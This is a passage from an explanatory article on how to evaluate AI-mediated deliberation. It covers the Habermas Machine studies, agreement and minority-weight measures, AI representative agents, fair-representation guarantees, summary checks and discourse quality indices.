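Three further groups, with 1,692 participants in all, went through the full process with the AI. At the end, they preferred the best revised statement to the best initial one 64% to 68% of the time.

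Effort justification, the tendency to value things we have worked for, does not seem to fully explain that preference. It might have led participants to prefer any statement that came after their critiques. Tessler and colleagues tested this with 245 new participants, who all wrote critiques. The AI had seen these critiques when it wrote some of the statements they ranked, but not others. Although participants had put in the same effort in either case, they ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, even after the researchers controlled for length.

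This is one of the best-designed experiments in the study because it varies only the content of the critiques. It shows that this content led participants to judge the revised statements as better. It can't show whether the revised statements were more substantial or just easier to endorse, since a critique can lead the AI to add a missing argument or delete an awkward one.

### The group agreement index

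Participants also rated a position, such as "The voting age should be 16", before and after the discussions. From these ratings Tessler and colleagues calculated a group agreement index, which is the gap between the percentage of the group who agree with the position and the percentage who disagree:

group agreement = |% who agree − % who disagree|

Suppose three people support lowering the voting age to 16 and two oppose it. The index is 60 − 40 = 20 points. If one opponent moves to neutral, it rises to 60 − 20 = 40. If that person then supports the change, it rises to 80 − 20 = 60. A unanimous group scores 100, whichever side it is on.

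The index rose by about 8 points on average after AI mediation (8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 in the three sets of participants). In a group of five, one person moving between neutral and either side usually changes the index by 20 points, so an average rise of 8 is equivalent to one such move in two of every five groups. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

The index doesn't measure how strongly people feel. A supporter who moves from "strongly agree" to "somewhat agree" leaves it unchanged, though that may be a bigger change of mind than an opponent's move from "somewhat disagree" to neutral. The index also doesn't show which side the majority is on. If a group goes from four in favour of votes at 16 and one opposed to one in favour and four opposed, the index is 60 both times.

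The agreement index can also rise by chance. Suppose one randomly chosen person switches sides for no reason in a group of three supporters and two opponents. Three times out of five, that person will be a supporter, and the index will stay at 20 because the group is still split three to two. Two times out of five, that person will be an opponent, and the index will rise to 60. A random switch would therefore raise the index by an average of 16 points in this group, but could only lower it in a unanimous group.

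A control group is therefore essential, and Tessler and colleagues had one. Another 372 people, in 75 groups, read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement. Their agreement index fell by only half a point. Random changes of mind should have affected them too, so they are a poor explanation for the rise in the mediated groups.

The control group doesn't completely isolate the effect of mediation, because its members also wrote no critiques. The mediated groups read the AI's statements, criticised one of them and then judged a second batch, and any of those steps might have brought people together. The human-mediator experiment had no critiques either, yet an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement beat the AI's, which hints that critiques may not be necessary. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the process, in which a human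 or AI mediator hears everyone privately and then proposes a text, may matter more than the use of AI.

They also found that people who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further towards the others' initial views. They take this as a sign that a good statement allows people to shift. But the shift could equally have caused the endorsement, since someone who has already moved towards the group's view will naturally endorse a statement of it.

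Participants themselves reported less change. In 60.3% of rounds they said their view hadn't changed, and in 30.1% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original paragraph as the best expression of their current view. Many evidently thought the AI had expressed their existing opinion better than they had in five minutes of writing.

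Convergence isn't always an improvement, because a group can converge by drifting further in the direction it was already leaning. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two AI systems in live discussions of Dutch climate policy. One summarised the discussion and looked for common ground, and the other raised arguments from people missing from the group. The summarising system seemed to push participants further towards their group's initial leaning. This is very weak evidence, because the experiment had only 16 students, in four groups, and no discussions without AI. Still, it suggests that anyone using the agreement index should check for this drift.

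### How much weight the minority gets

Majorities grew more often than minorities in the Habermas Machine experiments. About 77% of the AI-mediated rounds began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

To see whether the statements themselves favoured the majority, Tessler and colleagues used text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (768 of them here) that a language model assigns to a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can be pictured as a point in space. For each question, the researchers embedded a sentence that agreed with the position and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two points. They could then place any opinion or group statement along that line. If x is the text's embedding, a the agreeing sentence's and d the disagreeing sentence's, the position on a scale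 from d = 0 to a = 1 is

p(x) = (x − d) · (a − d) / |a − d|²

The next step treats the group statement as a mixture of majority and minority opinions. If the majority's average position is M, the minority's is m and the statement's is s, then

s = (1 − w) × M + w × m

where w is the weight of the minority. Suppose three supporters of votes at 16 have an average position of 0.8 and two opponents have an average of 0.2. A statement at 0.56 gives the minority a weight of 0.4, exactly its share of the group. In practice the researchers estimated the weights by regression over many groups, because one short text is a noisy measurement.

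On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the initial statement leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the revision gives the minority more weight than its share of the group.

That account is plausible, and the result is reassuring about the most obvious danger, that the AI would write down whatever three people out of five wanted. But the position score measures what people think only moderately well. Its correlation with participants' own ratings was 0.64, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation in those ratings.

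A vague statement can also score as giving the minority extra weight. Suppose the AI tells the five people that "the voting age is an important question on which views differ", and this falls at 0.5 on the line, as it might. The formula then gives the minority a weight of (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5, more than its 40% share, though the statement contains nothing either side said. A rise from 0.29 to 0.36 could therefore mean that the revised statements took up the minority's objections, or that they became vaguer.

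A statement that gives the minority's reasons looks the same on this line as one that only takes a middle position. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect in their 2026 paper because common ground often involves a new way of framing the issue that isn't a mixture of the original opinions. For example, the proposal to raise turnout without coercion has no obvious place on a line between compulsory and voluntary voting.

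The average can also hide groups in which the minority had no influence. It would still be 0.29 if the minority had a weight of 0.58 in half the groups and zero in the rest. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects to the Schulze method because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, and argues for rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every possible deliberation. The voting rule doesn't guarantee the good average in the 2024 experiments, which may depend on the AI happening to write conciliatory drafts.

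The result may not hold for larger groups either, because a minority opinion is harder to cover when there are many others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested AI summaries of 1,000 opinions on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI is changing people's lives. Every model was worse at representing the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority. The study measured whether a summary covered a person's opinion, so its scores aren't comparable with 0.29 or 0.36.

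### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online research platform. To check the results on a more representative sample, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies. It recruited 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

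Endorsement was about as high as before, and group agreement rose again. Because all the groups had the same questions, the researchers could also see whether different groups moved the same way. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
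| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The first two shifts were clear and the other three were marginal. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings wasn't statistically significant. At a public talk covered in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler said deeply entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected and described the approach as "minimally deliberative".

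That description fits the assembly, which left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that normally come first in a citizens' assembly. It also had no unmediated comparison group of its own. Some people may have become more favourable to reducing the prison population just because they spent several minutes writing about it, and we can't separate that from the effect of the AI's statements.

### Did the AI push people?

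Four of the five shifts in the table went in a direction that British voters would probably associate with the left. People may move that way when they think carefully about prisons and asylum, or the AI's statements may have leaned that way and influenced participants.

Tessler and colleagues tested the second explanation using the same line between agreeing and disagreeing. They calculated the share of the AI's statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion, and checked whether groups with more such statements moved further towards agreeing. The estimated link was positive but not statistically significant (coefficient 0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.152). A similar test in the earlier experiments, of whether statements that leaned towards the majority drew people towards it, gave a coefficient of 0.058 (standard error 0.07).

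The article's summary says the shifts in the assembly "were not attributable to biases in the AI". The test doesn't support a statement that firm. A 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with no link and with a link twice as strong as the estimate. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues wrote that the analysis "revealed no statistical relationship", which a reader could easily take to mean that there is none.

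To show that any effect is negligible, the researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a link would be worrying, then collect enough data to rule out anything that large. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Even this test would miss two kinds of bias. If the AI leaned the same way to the same degree in every group, there would be no differences between groups to detect. And if the AI chose persuasive facts for one side but kept its overall position in the middle, it would look unbiased on this measure.

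### Later work

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators, but Google DeepMind has published the questions and the participants' ratings, so other researchers can redo the analysis. The 56% figure comes from a system built on a 2022 model, so it is not an estimate of how today's AI would do against people, let alone against professional mediators.

Newer experiments have mostly tested other things, such as live AI facilitators in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), where groups divided a charity budget. The most direct successor to the Habermas Machine is Habermolt, a public website that involves people less directly (Low, Duys and colleagues, *Habermolt*, 2026). Bakker, a lead author of the 2024 study, also co-wrote this paper. The site gives each user an AI agent that interviews them and then deliberates for them. The agents write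 opinions, propose group statements and rank them, and the Schulze method determines the winner.

Low and colleagues compared this process with nine other ways of producing a statement, using ten deliberations from the site. Two AI models judged the results. For representativeness, they decided which of two statements better matched each agent's profile and opinion, and the score is the share of these contests won against a plain AI draft. For actionability, they rated from 1 to 5 how close the statement came to a policy that somebody could carry out. Three of the ten methods show the pattern:

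| Method | Representativeness (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI draft | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| AI draft with an instruction to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank statements | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two qualities trade off, since a statement that names an actor or a deadline will lose some agents' support. This is the problem of bland statements again, and a good reason to report endorsement only alongside some measure of content.

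However, the numbers are less reliable than the conclusion. The GPT judge rated the specific draft far less representative than the plain one. The Claude judge rated it much more representative than the plain draft and close to the agents' own statement, so by its verdicts being specific reduced representativeness only slightly. Ten deliberations and two judges that disagree this much are not enough to establish the size of the trade-off, and no human participants rated the statements.

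Agents also reach high agreement more easily than people do. Opinions that Habermolt's agents wrote on their own were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Users can correct what their agent has written, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents had ever done so. A statement could therefore win broad support on Habermolt partly because the agents write alike, even if the people they represent disagree.

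## Checking whether a statement or summary represents everyone

A single group statement can't express two incompatible views equally well, and a large group may hold five or six. One solution is to write several statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach and defines mathematically when a set of statements, called a slate, represents a group. An evaluator can apply the definition without deciding which view is right.

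### A guarantee for every large enough group

Suppose ten people discuss the voting age and an AI system is allowed to present two statements. Each statement should then represent five people. More generally, with n people and k statements, any group of at least n/k people who share a strong preference has a claim to a statement that reflects it.

Fish and colleagues ask people how well a statement captures their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). This differs from asking whether they agree, since people can agree with a vague statement that leaves out most of what they think. Suppose five of the ten want votes at 16, five want to keep 18, and they would rate three possible statements like this:

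| Statement | Five supporters | Five opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age to 16, because 16-year-olds can work and pay tax | 6 | 0 |
| Keep it at 18, because voting takes maturity | 0 | 6 |
| Young people's voices matter | 3 | 3 |

The evaluator assigns five people to each statement on the slate, then looks for a group with a legitimate complaint. That means at least five people who would all give some other statement a certain rating or better, and who all rate their assigned statement below it. The slate passes if at least one way of assigning people leaves no such group. Fish and colleagues call this balanced justified representation. In symbols, there must be an assignment ω for which no group S, statement α and threshold θ satisfy

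|S| ≥ n/k, with uᵢ(α) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

where uᵢ is person i's rating and ω(i) is the statement assigned to that person.

A slate of the first two statements passes, because everyone can have a statement they rate 6. A slate of the first and third fails, because the five opponents can't get a statement they rate above 3, and all five would rate "keep it at 18" a 6. The test compares the slate with any statement somebody could write, so an AI can't pass by leaving the opponents' best statement out of its drafts. Bland statements also do badly on this test, unlike on a simple endorsement score.

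The guarantee does not protect every minority, though. If one opponent changes sides, the split is six to four, and four people are too few to be guaranteed one of two statements. A slate with two different arguments for votes at 16 could still pass, even though neither statement represents the four opponents. With three statements, n/k falls from 5 to 3.3, and the same four people qualify. Whoever chooses the number of statements therefore decides how large a minority must be to be guaranteed one.

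A group also can't object once one of its members is satisfied. In the five-five split, suppose one opponent would also give a 6 to "hold a referendum", which the other four rate at 1. A slate of "lower it to 16" and "hold a referendum" then passes, because only four people are badly served. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger rule, under which a group could object whenever all its members preferred another statement to the one representing them, but sometimes no slate can satisfy that rule.

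*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes another standard, diversity, under which as many people as possible should approve of at least one statement. In the six-four case, this favours one statement for each side. It would do the same if the split were nine to one, so a lone dissenter would get half the slate.

### What happens when the AI guesses wrong

Fish and colleagues also prove that one procedure always produces a passing slate. For the ten people, the AI searches for the statement whose fifth-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the five people who rate it highest, then repeats the search for the other five. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called this the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation.

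The proof assumes that the AI can predict exactly how each person would rate any statement, and that it can always find the best statement for a group. Real models can only estimate these ratings. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 US residents who had written at length about abortion and rated five example statements. The model predicted each person's fifth rating from their written answers and other four ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

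A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), shows how such errors weaken the guarantee. If every predicted rating is within β of the true one, and every generated statement is within δ of the best available, the guarantee holds only up to a margin of 2β + δ. Even if the generated statements were the best available (δ = 0), a β of 0.93 would mean that a group could get statements almost two points worse than an alternative without violating the guarantee. The actual margin would be larger, because 0.93 was the average error and β has to cover the largest one.

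The procedure still did well in practice. Fish and colleagues used it to write five statements about abortion, then showed them to 100 new people. They assigned 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". But 78 out of 100 gave those top two ratings to a slate that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, with no guarantee. This suggests that most of the success came from the language model and that the formal procedure added a little.

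Fish and colleagues looked for valid complaints against each slate by checking whether people would have preferred a statement from the other slate. A valid complaint needed a group of 20 people, but the largest group with a complaint had five people for the researchers' own slate and nine for the single-prompt slate. This check can't detect a complaint based on a statement that neither slate contained. For important decisions, they therefore suggest that participants also vote on statements written by other participants, and that the group adopt the slate only if those votes reveal no valid complaint.

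### Are the predictions equally good for everyone?

A model with an average error of 0.93 could still predict one side well and the other badly. Tessler and colleagues require fair prediction from systems like the Habermas Machine, which ranks drafts by predicting each person's preferences.

Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a statement or summary represents everyone, because it doesn't show whether the errors fall mainly on one group. For example, a model might predict the votes of 100 people, 60 of them Democrats and 40 Republicans, and get 85 right. If it mistakes eight Republicans for Democrats and seven Democrats for Republicans, it predicts a Democratic share of 61%, close to the true 60%. If all 15 errors are Republicans mistaken for Democrats, it predicts 75% with the same accuracy.

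Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, measured the second kind of error. They gave two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, short profiles of real American voters and asked for each person's vote in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 presidential election. A group's error is the gap between its predicted and reported Democratic shares, and the headline measure is the error of the worst-served group:

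ε_max = max over groups r of |predicted share of r − reported share of r|

For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, and their overall Democratic shares were within about 3 points of the actual result. But both overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by almost 14 points, though this figure is imprecise because the group had only 89 people. Claude's errors for men are harder to dismiss, since it underestimated their Democratic share by 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points in the three elections and predicted a gap between men and women about three times the real one.

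Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer changed almost nothing, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters. Adding an instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made the results worse, raising the 2020 error for Native American voters from 12 points to 26. Nobody could have predicted which detail to withhold from the profiles. Removing gender cut the largest gender error by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama, but removing race raised the average racial error by more than 40% for both models.

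These models had only profile details, such as age, education and ideology. A mediator that reads people's own paragraphs has much better information, so its errors may be smaller. To check this with the same test, the evaluator asks participants to rate a few statements, has the AI predict those ratings without seeing them, and records how far the predictions are too high or too low for each group. The groups should include the two sides of the question and people who write little or awkwardly, as well as the usual demographic categories. The evaluator also has to rerun the test for each new model and topic. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reviews evidence that the groups a model misrepresents vary arbitrarily across models and subjects.

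### When an AI agent takes your place

Prediction errors matter even more on Habermolt, where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent keeps notes on its user and can join new discussions while the user is away, so a mistake about the user affects both the opinion the agent writes and how it ranks the statements.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) proposes a test for agents that stand in for people in group decisions. An agent is a good representative if the group's outcome has the same value to everyone involved as the outcome it would have reached with the user present, even if the agent doesn't use the user's words. An evaluator could run a discussion twice, once with the person and once with the agent, and compare the results.

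This standard is sensible for a group of five, but in a group of a thousand almost any agent would pass, because one participant rarely changes the outcome. If all thousand agents are slightly biased in the same direction, each passes when tested alone, even though together they produce the wrong statement. To detect this, the evaluator would have to replace all the participants with agents at once.

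The opinions of Habermolt's agents are so alike that there is some reason to worry about a shared lean. Low and colleagues found about the same similarity among agents that users run themselves. Those agents presumably use a wider range of models, so one model's tendencies are an unlikely cause. Longer notes on the user didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. But similarity is only indirect evidence of a shared lean, since people who agree should have agents that agree.

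Users can correct their agents, though hardly any do. To encourage corrections, another AI model compares each agent's recent actions with its notes on the user, and a weekly email highlights the action most likely to misrepresent that user. This catches agents that depart from their notes but misses errors in the notes themselves. When a user does make a correction, the site has no way to distinguish an agent's mistake from a change in the user's views, and it doesn't change the agent's contributions to other discussions.

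Few corrections could mean that users are satisfied or that they never check what their agent wrote. To find out which, the site could ask 50 randomly chosen users to write their own opinion on a question before seeing their agent's version, then ask how well that version captures their opinion.

### DeliberationBank

Often the output is a summary for officials, covering hundreds of opinions. DeliberationBank, the dataset introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tests AI summaries of this kind against human judgement. For each of ten questions on policy, technology and social media, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, making 3,000 in all. Five AI models turned sets of these opinions into 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an opinion of their own and scored a summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

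- representativeness, or how well it captures that person's opinion
- informativeness
- neutrality
- policy approval, or how suitable it seems as a basis for decisions

The raters had not contributed to the summaries they scored. If a summary drew on only ten opinions and none resembled the rater's, the rater could score it low for representativeness even if it represented those ten opinions well.

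The researchers wanted an AI judge that could replace these raters, because hiring thousands of people for every new model is impractical. They gave general-purpose language models the same questions, opinions and summaries, and compared their scores with the human ones. The correlation was at most 0.4 on every dimension, where 1 would be perfect, so they trained a small model on 3,600 of the human annotations. Its scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with the human scores, against about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. It is hard to know how good 0.48 is, because only one person rated each pairing of an opinion with a summary, and two people with the same opinion might not have agreed much more closely.

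The researchers then used the trained judge to score summaries by 18 models. Overall average scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, with GPT-5 Mini highest and the smallest model lowest. Scores improved as models were given more opinions to summarise, up to about 100 opinions, but didn't improve after that. The order of the 18 models is weak evidence of how well they represent opinions, because the judge's ranking of five models on representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, and a random ordering of five models would match the human ranking at least that well about one time in six.

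In the test with 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, the researchers counted people as a minority if they said their view differed from that of most Americans. Scores for how well these people's opinions were represented were lower by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and by about 0.02 on how AI is changing people's lives. The 0.08 difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models' overall scores.

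They also tried a definition of minority that doesn't rely on self-description, using text embeddings to find opinions within each side or topic that were unlike their neighbours, such as one that praised tariffs for restarting conversations about race. These scored lower too, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps. The two definitions picked out almost entirely different people. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something ordinary, often with a phrase like "I'm not sure".

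However, all these gaps are in scores given by the AI judge, which may score unusual or hesitant opinions lower whatever the summary contains. The random groups don't rule this out, because they contain mostly ordinary opinions. Researchers could test this by writing a few summaries that plainly include the unusual opinions and seeing whether the judge's scores for those opinions rise to normal.

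### Checking a summary of a thousand opinions

A summary can include something nobody said or leave out something people did say. The first fault is easier to find. The AI lists the opinions that support each sentence, with a quotation from each, and a checker looks up a few of them.

To find omissions, the checker has to start from the opinions. Suppose she draws 100 of the 1,000 at random and finds that the summary misses eight of them. The summary then probably misses between 4% and 15% of all the opinions, an estimate precise enough to compare two summaries. But a sample of this size can't be relied on to include rare views. If ten people in the thousand share a point, a random 100 will contain none of them about a third of the time.

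Checkers also have to decide what an opinion is about, which is difficult. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four AI models read 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. On a sample of 150 comments labelled by a person, the models were right at least 92% of the time about whether the writer supported the rule. But all four agreed on the main theme of only 1.4% of the comments. For example, when a convenience store worker complained that fresh food would spoil, the models labelled the theme "small store burden", "inventory waste" and (twice) "small business impact".

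The 1.4% figure probably exaggerates the problem, since an official who read any of those labels would get roughly the right idea. When the models had to choose from 17 expert-written categories, they all agreed on 30% of comments. That is still low, so the choice of model affects which arguments look common. Najera and colleagues suggest having people read the comments on which models disagree. This is a good use of limited time, although four models can also agree on a bad reading.

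Clustering gives a cheaper check on omissions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) groups the opinions within a political party and defines

coverage gap = share of clusters the AI statement covers − share the party's press release covers

Across 12 proposals put to Swiss voters, AI statements of at most 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) generally covered more clusters than the parties' press releases did. But the opinions came from AI agents playing the lawmakers, and parties don't write press releases to show their internal disagreements. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) compares a summary of a sample with a summary of all the opinions. This shows whether the sample was good enough, but a sample summary that leaves out a minority still gets a high score if the full summary leaves out the same minority.

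A second AI model could also act as a critic, reading the opinions in batches and listing points that the summary omits, with quotations and a count of how many people made each one. A person can confirm an omission from three quotations in a minute, whereas finding it among a thousand opinions would take days. The count matters because every short summary omits something, so a critic can always find another point to list. To measure the critic's reliability, an evaluator can delete known points from good summaries and see how often the critic notices. It helps if the critic is a different model from the one that wrote the summary, since a model may overlook the same point twice.

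Another approach is to summarise in stages. With 1,000 opinions, for example, the AI summarises 100 groups of ten, then summarises those summaries ten at a time, and finally combines the last ten. This makes 111 summaries, each short enough to check against its ten inputs. Participants can check the one that contains their own opinion, and a checker can trace any sentence in the final text back to the people who said it.

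Summarizing in groups can lose a view that is common overall but rare in every group. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people make the same unusual point, and the AI drops any point that only one of its ten inputs contains. If the groups are random, only one or two of the 100 groups will include two of these people. The point will almost certainly be gone after the next round, though anyone who read all the opinions would have seen it 20 times. Grouping similar opinions together avoids this, but then the evaluator has to trust the AI's initial sorting.

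Widely shared views can disappear as well. Suppose each group of ten likes a statement about its own town just as much as one that all 1,000 people share. The AI may choose the local statement every time, and then the shared one never reaches the second round. Fish and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that, with 1,000 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee fair representation if the AI writes statements for at most 160 people at a time. The proof doesn't cover summaries of summaries, but they can fail in the same way.

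Fish and colleagues regard their examples as contrived. They show that if people's opinions vary in a reasonably orderly way, the AI can write statements from random samples of the whole population, and the sample size doesn't have to grow with the population. Their procedure still checks each statement against the predicted ratings of everyone not yet assigned a statement. A staged system could borrow this step by sending the final text back to all 1,000 participants, or a random few hundred, and asking how well it captures their views.

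### People who never took part

These checks cover only people who contributed an opinion, and some people will stay away because an AI is involved. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, chosen to match the adult population. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, three done by humans and three by AI, and said how interested they would be in joining a deliberation with that kind of help.

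Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), a small effect given the average of 3.95 and standard deviation of 1.98. Expected quality was lower by a similar amount. People were especially wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, as AI mediators do, but judged AI fact-checking much like fact-checking by humans.

People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI were about as willing to join either kind of session, while sceptics were noticeably less willing to join one run by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide, unlike the familiar ones of education and income. They have good evidence that attitudes to AI matter, but much less that education and income don't also affect how people react to AI, because the interactions they planned to test all involved technology or AI.

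Participants in the experiment did not have to give up an evening, and none had tried the AI. People in the Habermas Machine experiments mostly liked its statements, so the reluctance might fade with experience. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they try the AI, and the satisfaction scores come only from those who accepted.

Even a modest difference in acceptance rates can change who takes part. Suppose half the population is wary of AI, and 8% of the wary accept an invitation, compared with 10% of everyone else. The wary then make up 44% of participants instead of 50%. This would matter a great deal for a discussion of AI regulation, but hardly at all for one about the voting age, unless distrust of AI goes along with a view on that question. Organisers could measure the effect by inviting some people to sessions with a human mediator and others to sessions with an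 AI mediator, telling them truthfully which, and comparing who accepts.

They can then give more weight to the sceptics who did come, which corrects the numbers but can't add arguments that nobody in the room made. Asking an AI to write the missing contributions is a poor substitute. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with those that people and organisations had submitted. About 60% of the claims in the AI comments concerned procedure, against 16% in the human ones, and claims from experience were almost absent, at 0.8%. An AI simulating a 16-year-old would probably write little about what it is like to work and pay tax without a vote.

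## Scoring the quality of the discussion itself

A group statement can represent everyone fairly even if nobody in the group listened to anybody else. To find out whether people exchanged reasons, an evaluator has to assess the discussion itself. Political scientists have developed two main instruments for this, and the same discussion can score well on one and badly on the other. With the Discourse Quality Index, coders score what people say. With the Deliberative Reason Index, researchers compare people's private survey answers before and after the discussion, without using the transcript.

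### The Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, turned Habermas's conditions for a fair discussion into a coding scheme. A coder divides the transcript into speeches and codes only those that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or shouldn't decide. Each of these speeches gets codes in seven categories:

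| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason, but no link to the demand; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more |
| Content of justification | 0: interests of a particular group; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: helping the worst off |
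| Respect for the groups affected | 0: only negative remarks; 1: neither positive nor negative; 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for other people's demands | The same three codes |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions but disparages them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: sticks to a position; 1: offers a compromise on some other issue; 2: offers a compromise on this one |

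Steenbergen and colleagues left out Habermas's condition of sincerity because a coder can't observe whether a speaker is sincere. Their participation code records interruptions but not whether one person does most of the talking.

Suppose Priya opens a discussion of the voting age by saying, "We should lower it to 16, because 16-year-olds can work." Tom replies, "What a silly idea. A paper round doesn't make anyone a voter. Keep it at 18, because that's when people can be called for jury service, and rights should come with duties." Then Lena says, "I see the sense in both proposals, and Tom is right that duties matter. But the 16-year-olds I teach are thoughtful people. Why not start with local elections? They'd cast their first vote while a teacher could explain the ballot, so more of them would turn out. Councils also run the buses they take to work, so they'd be voting on something they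 know. The whole country gains when more people vote."

| Category | Priya | Tom | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0 | 1 | 0 and 2a |
| Respect for groups | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Respect for demands | not coded | 0 | 2 |
| Respect for counterarguments | not coded | 1 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Priya has no codes for demands or counterarguments because nobody had made any before she spoke. Her 1 for justification is debatable, because the rules let a coder fill in a missing link if everyone present would obviously understand it. A coder who thinks they would all understand that workers pay tax and taxpayers deserve a say would give her a 2.

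Steenbergen and colleagues calculate a total by adding up the categories that vary within a debate and correlate with one another. They tried the index on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues, where their main total combined justification, respect for groups and one point for any appeal to the common good. Priya scores 2 on that total, Tom scores 3 and Lena scores 6, the maximum. Tom scores higher than Priya despite being rude to her because the total excludes the categories in which his rudeness counts. Anyone who reports a score from this index should therefore state which categories it includes.

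The two coders of that debate agreed on 91.5% of their 504 judgements. This slightly overstates the index's reliability, because in three of the nine sets of judgements every speech got the same code. Without those three sets, agreement was about 87%, and on level of justification it was 73%. Both coders also helped invent the index, so a new team may agree less often.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

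Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, object that the Discourse Quality Index can't show whether people are weighing the relevant considerations. They instead measure how well a group's opinions and choices fit together. People should want similar policies to the extent that they see the issue similarly. A group can meet this standard without agreeing on anything, so their measure is a numerical test for the kind of meta-consensus that Niemeyer and Dryzek had proposed.

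Before and after the discussion, each person privately rates 20 to 40 statements taken from public debate (the considerations) and ranks a handful of policy options. For each pair of people, the evaluator calculates how strongly their ratings of the considerations correlate, and separately how strongly their rankings of the options correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two people have the same order, and −1 means that they have opposite orders. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

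DRI = 1 − 2 × (average over all pairs of |r_considerations − r_options|)

Suppose three people rank four considerations about the voting age by how much they agree with each: workers deserve a say, voting early forms a habit, voting takes maturity, and teenagers copy their parents. Ana ranks them in the order listed, and Ben ranks them in reverse. Cara puts maturity first, then habit, parents and workers. They also rank three possible voting ages. Ana's order is 16, 17, 18; Ben's is 18, 17, 16; and Cara's is 17, 16, 18.

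| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on options | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ana and Cara | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Ben and Cara | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

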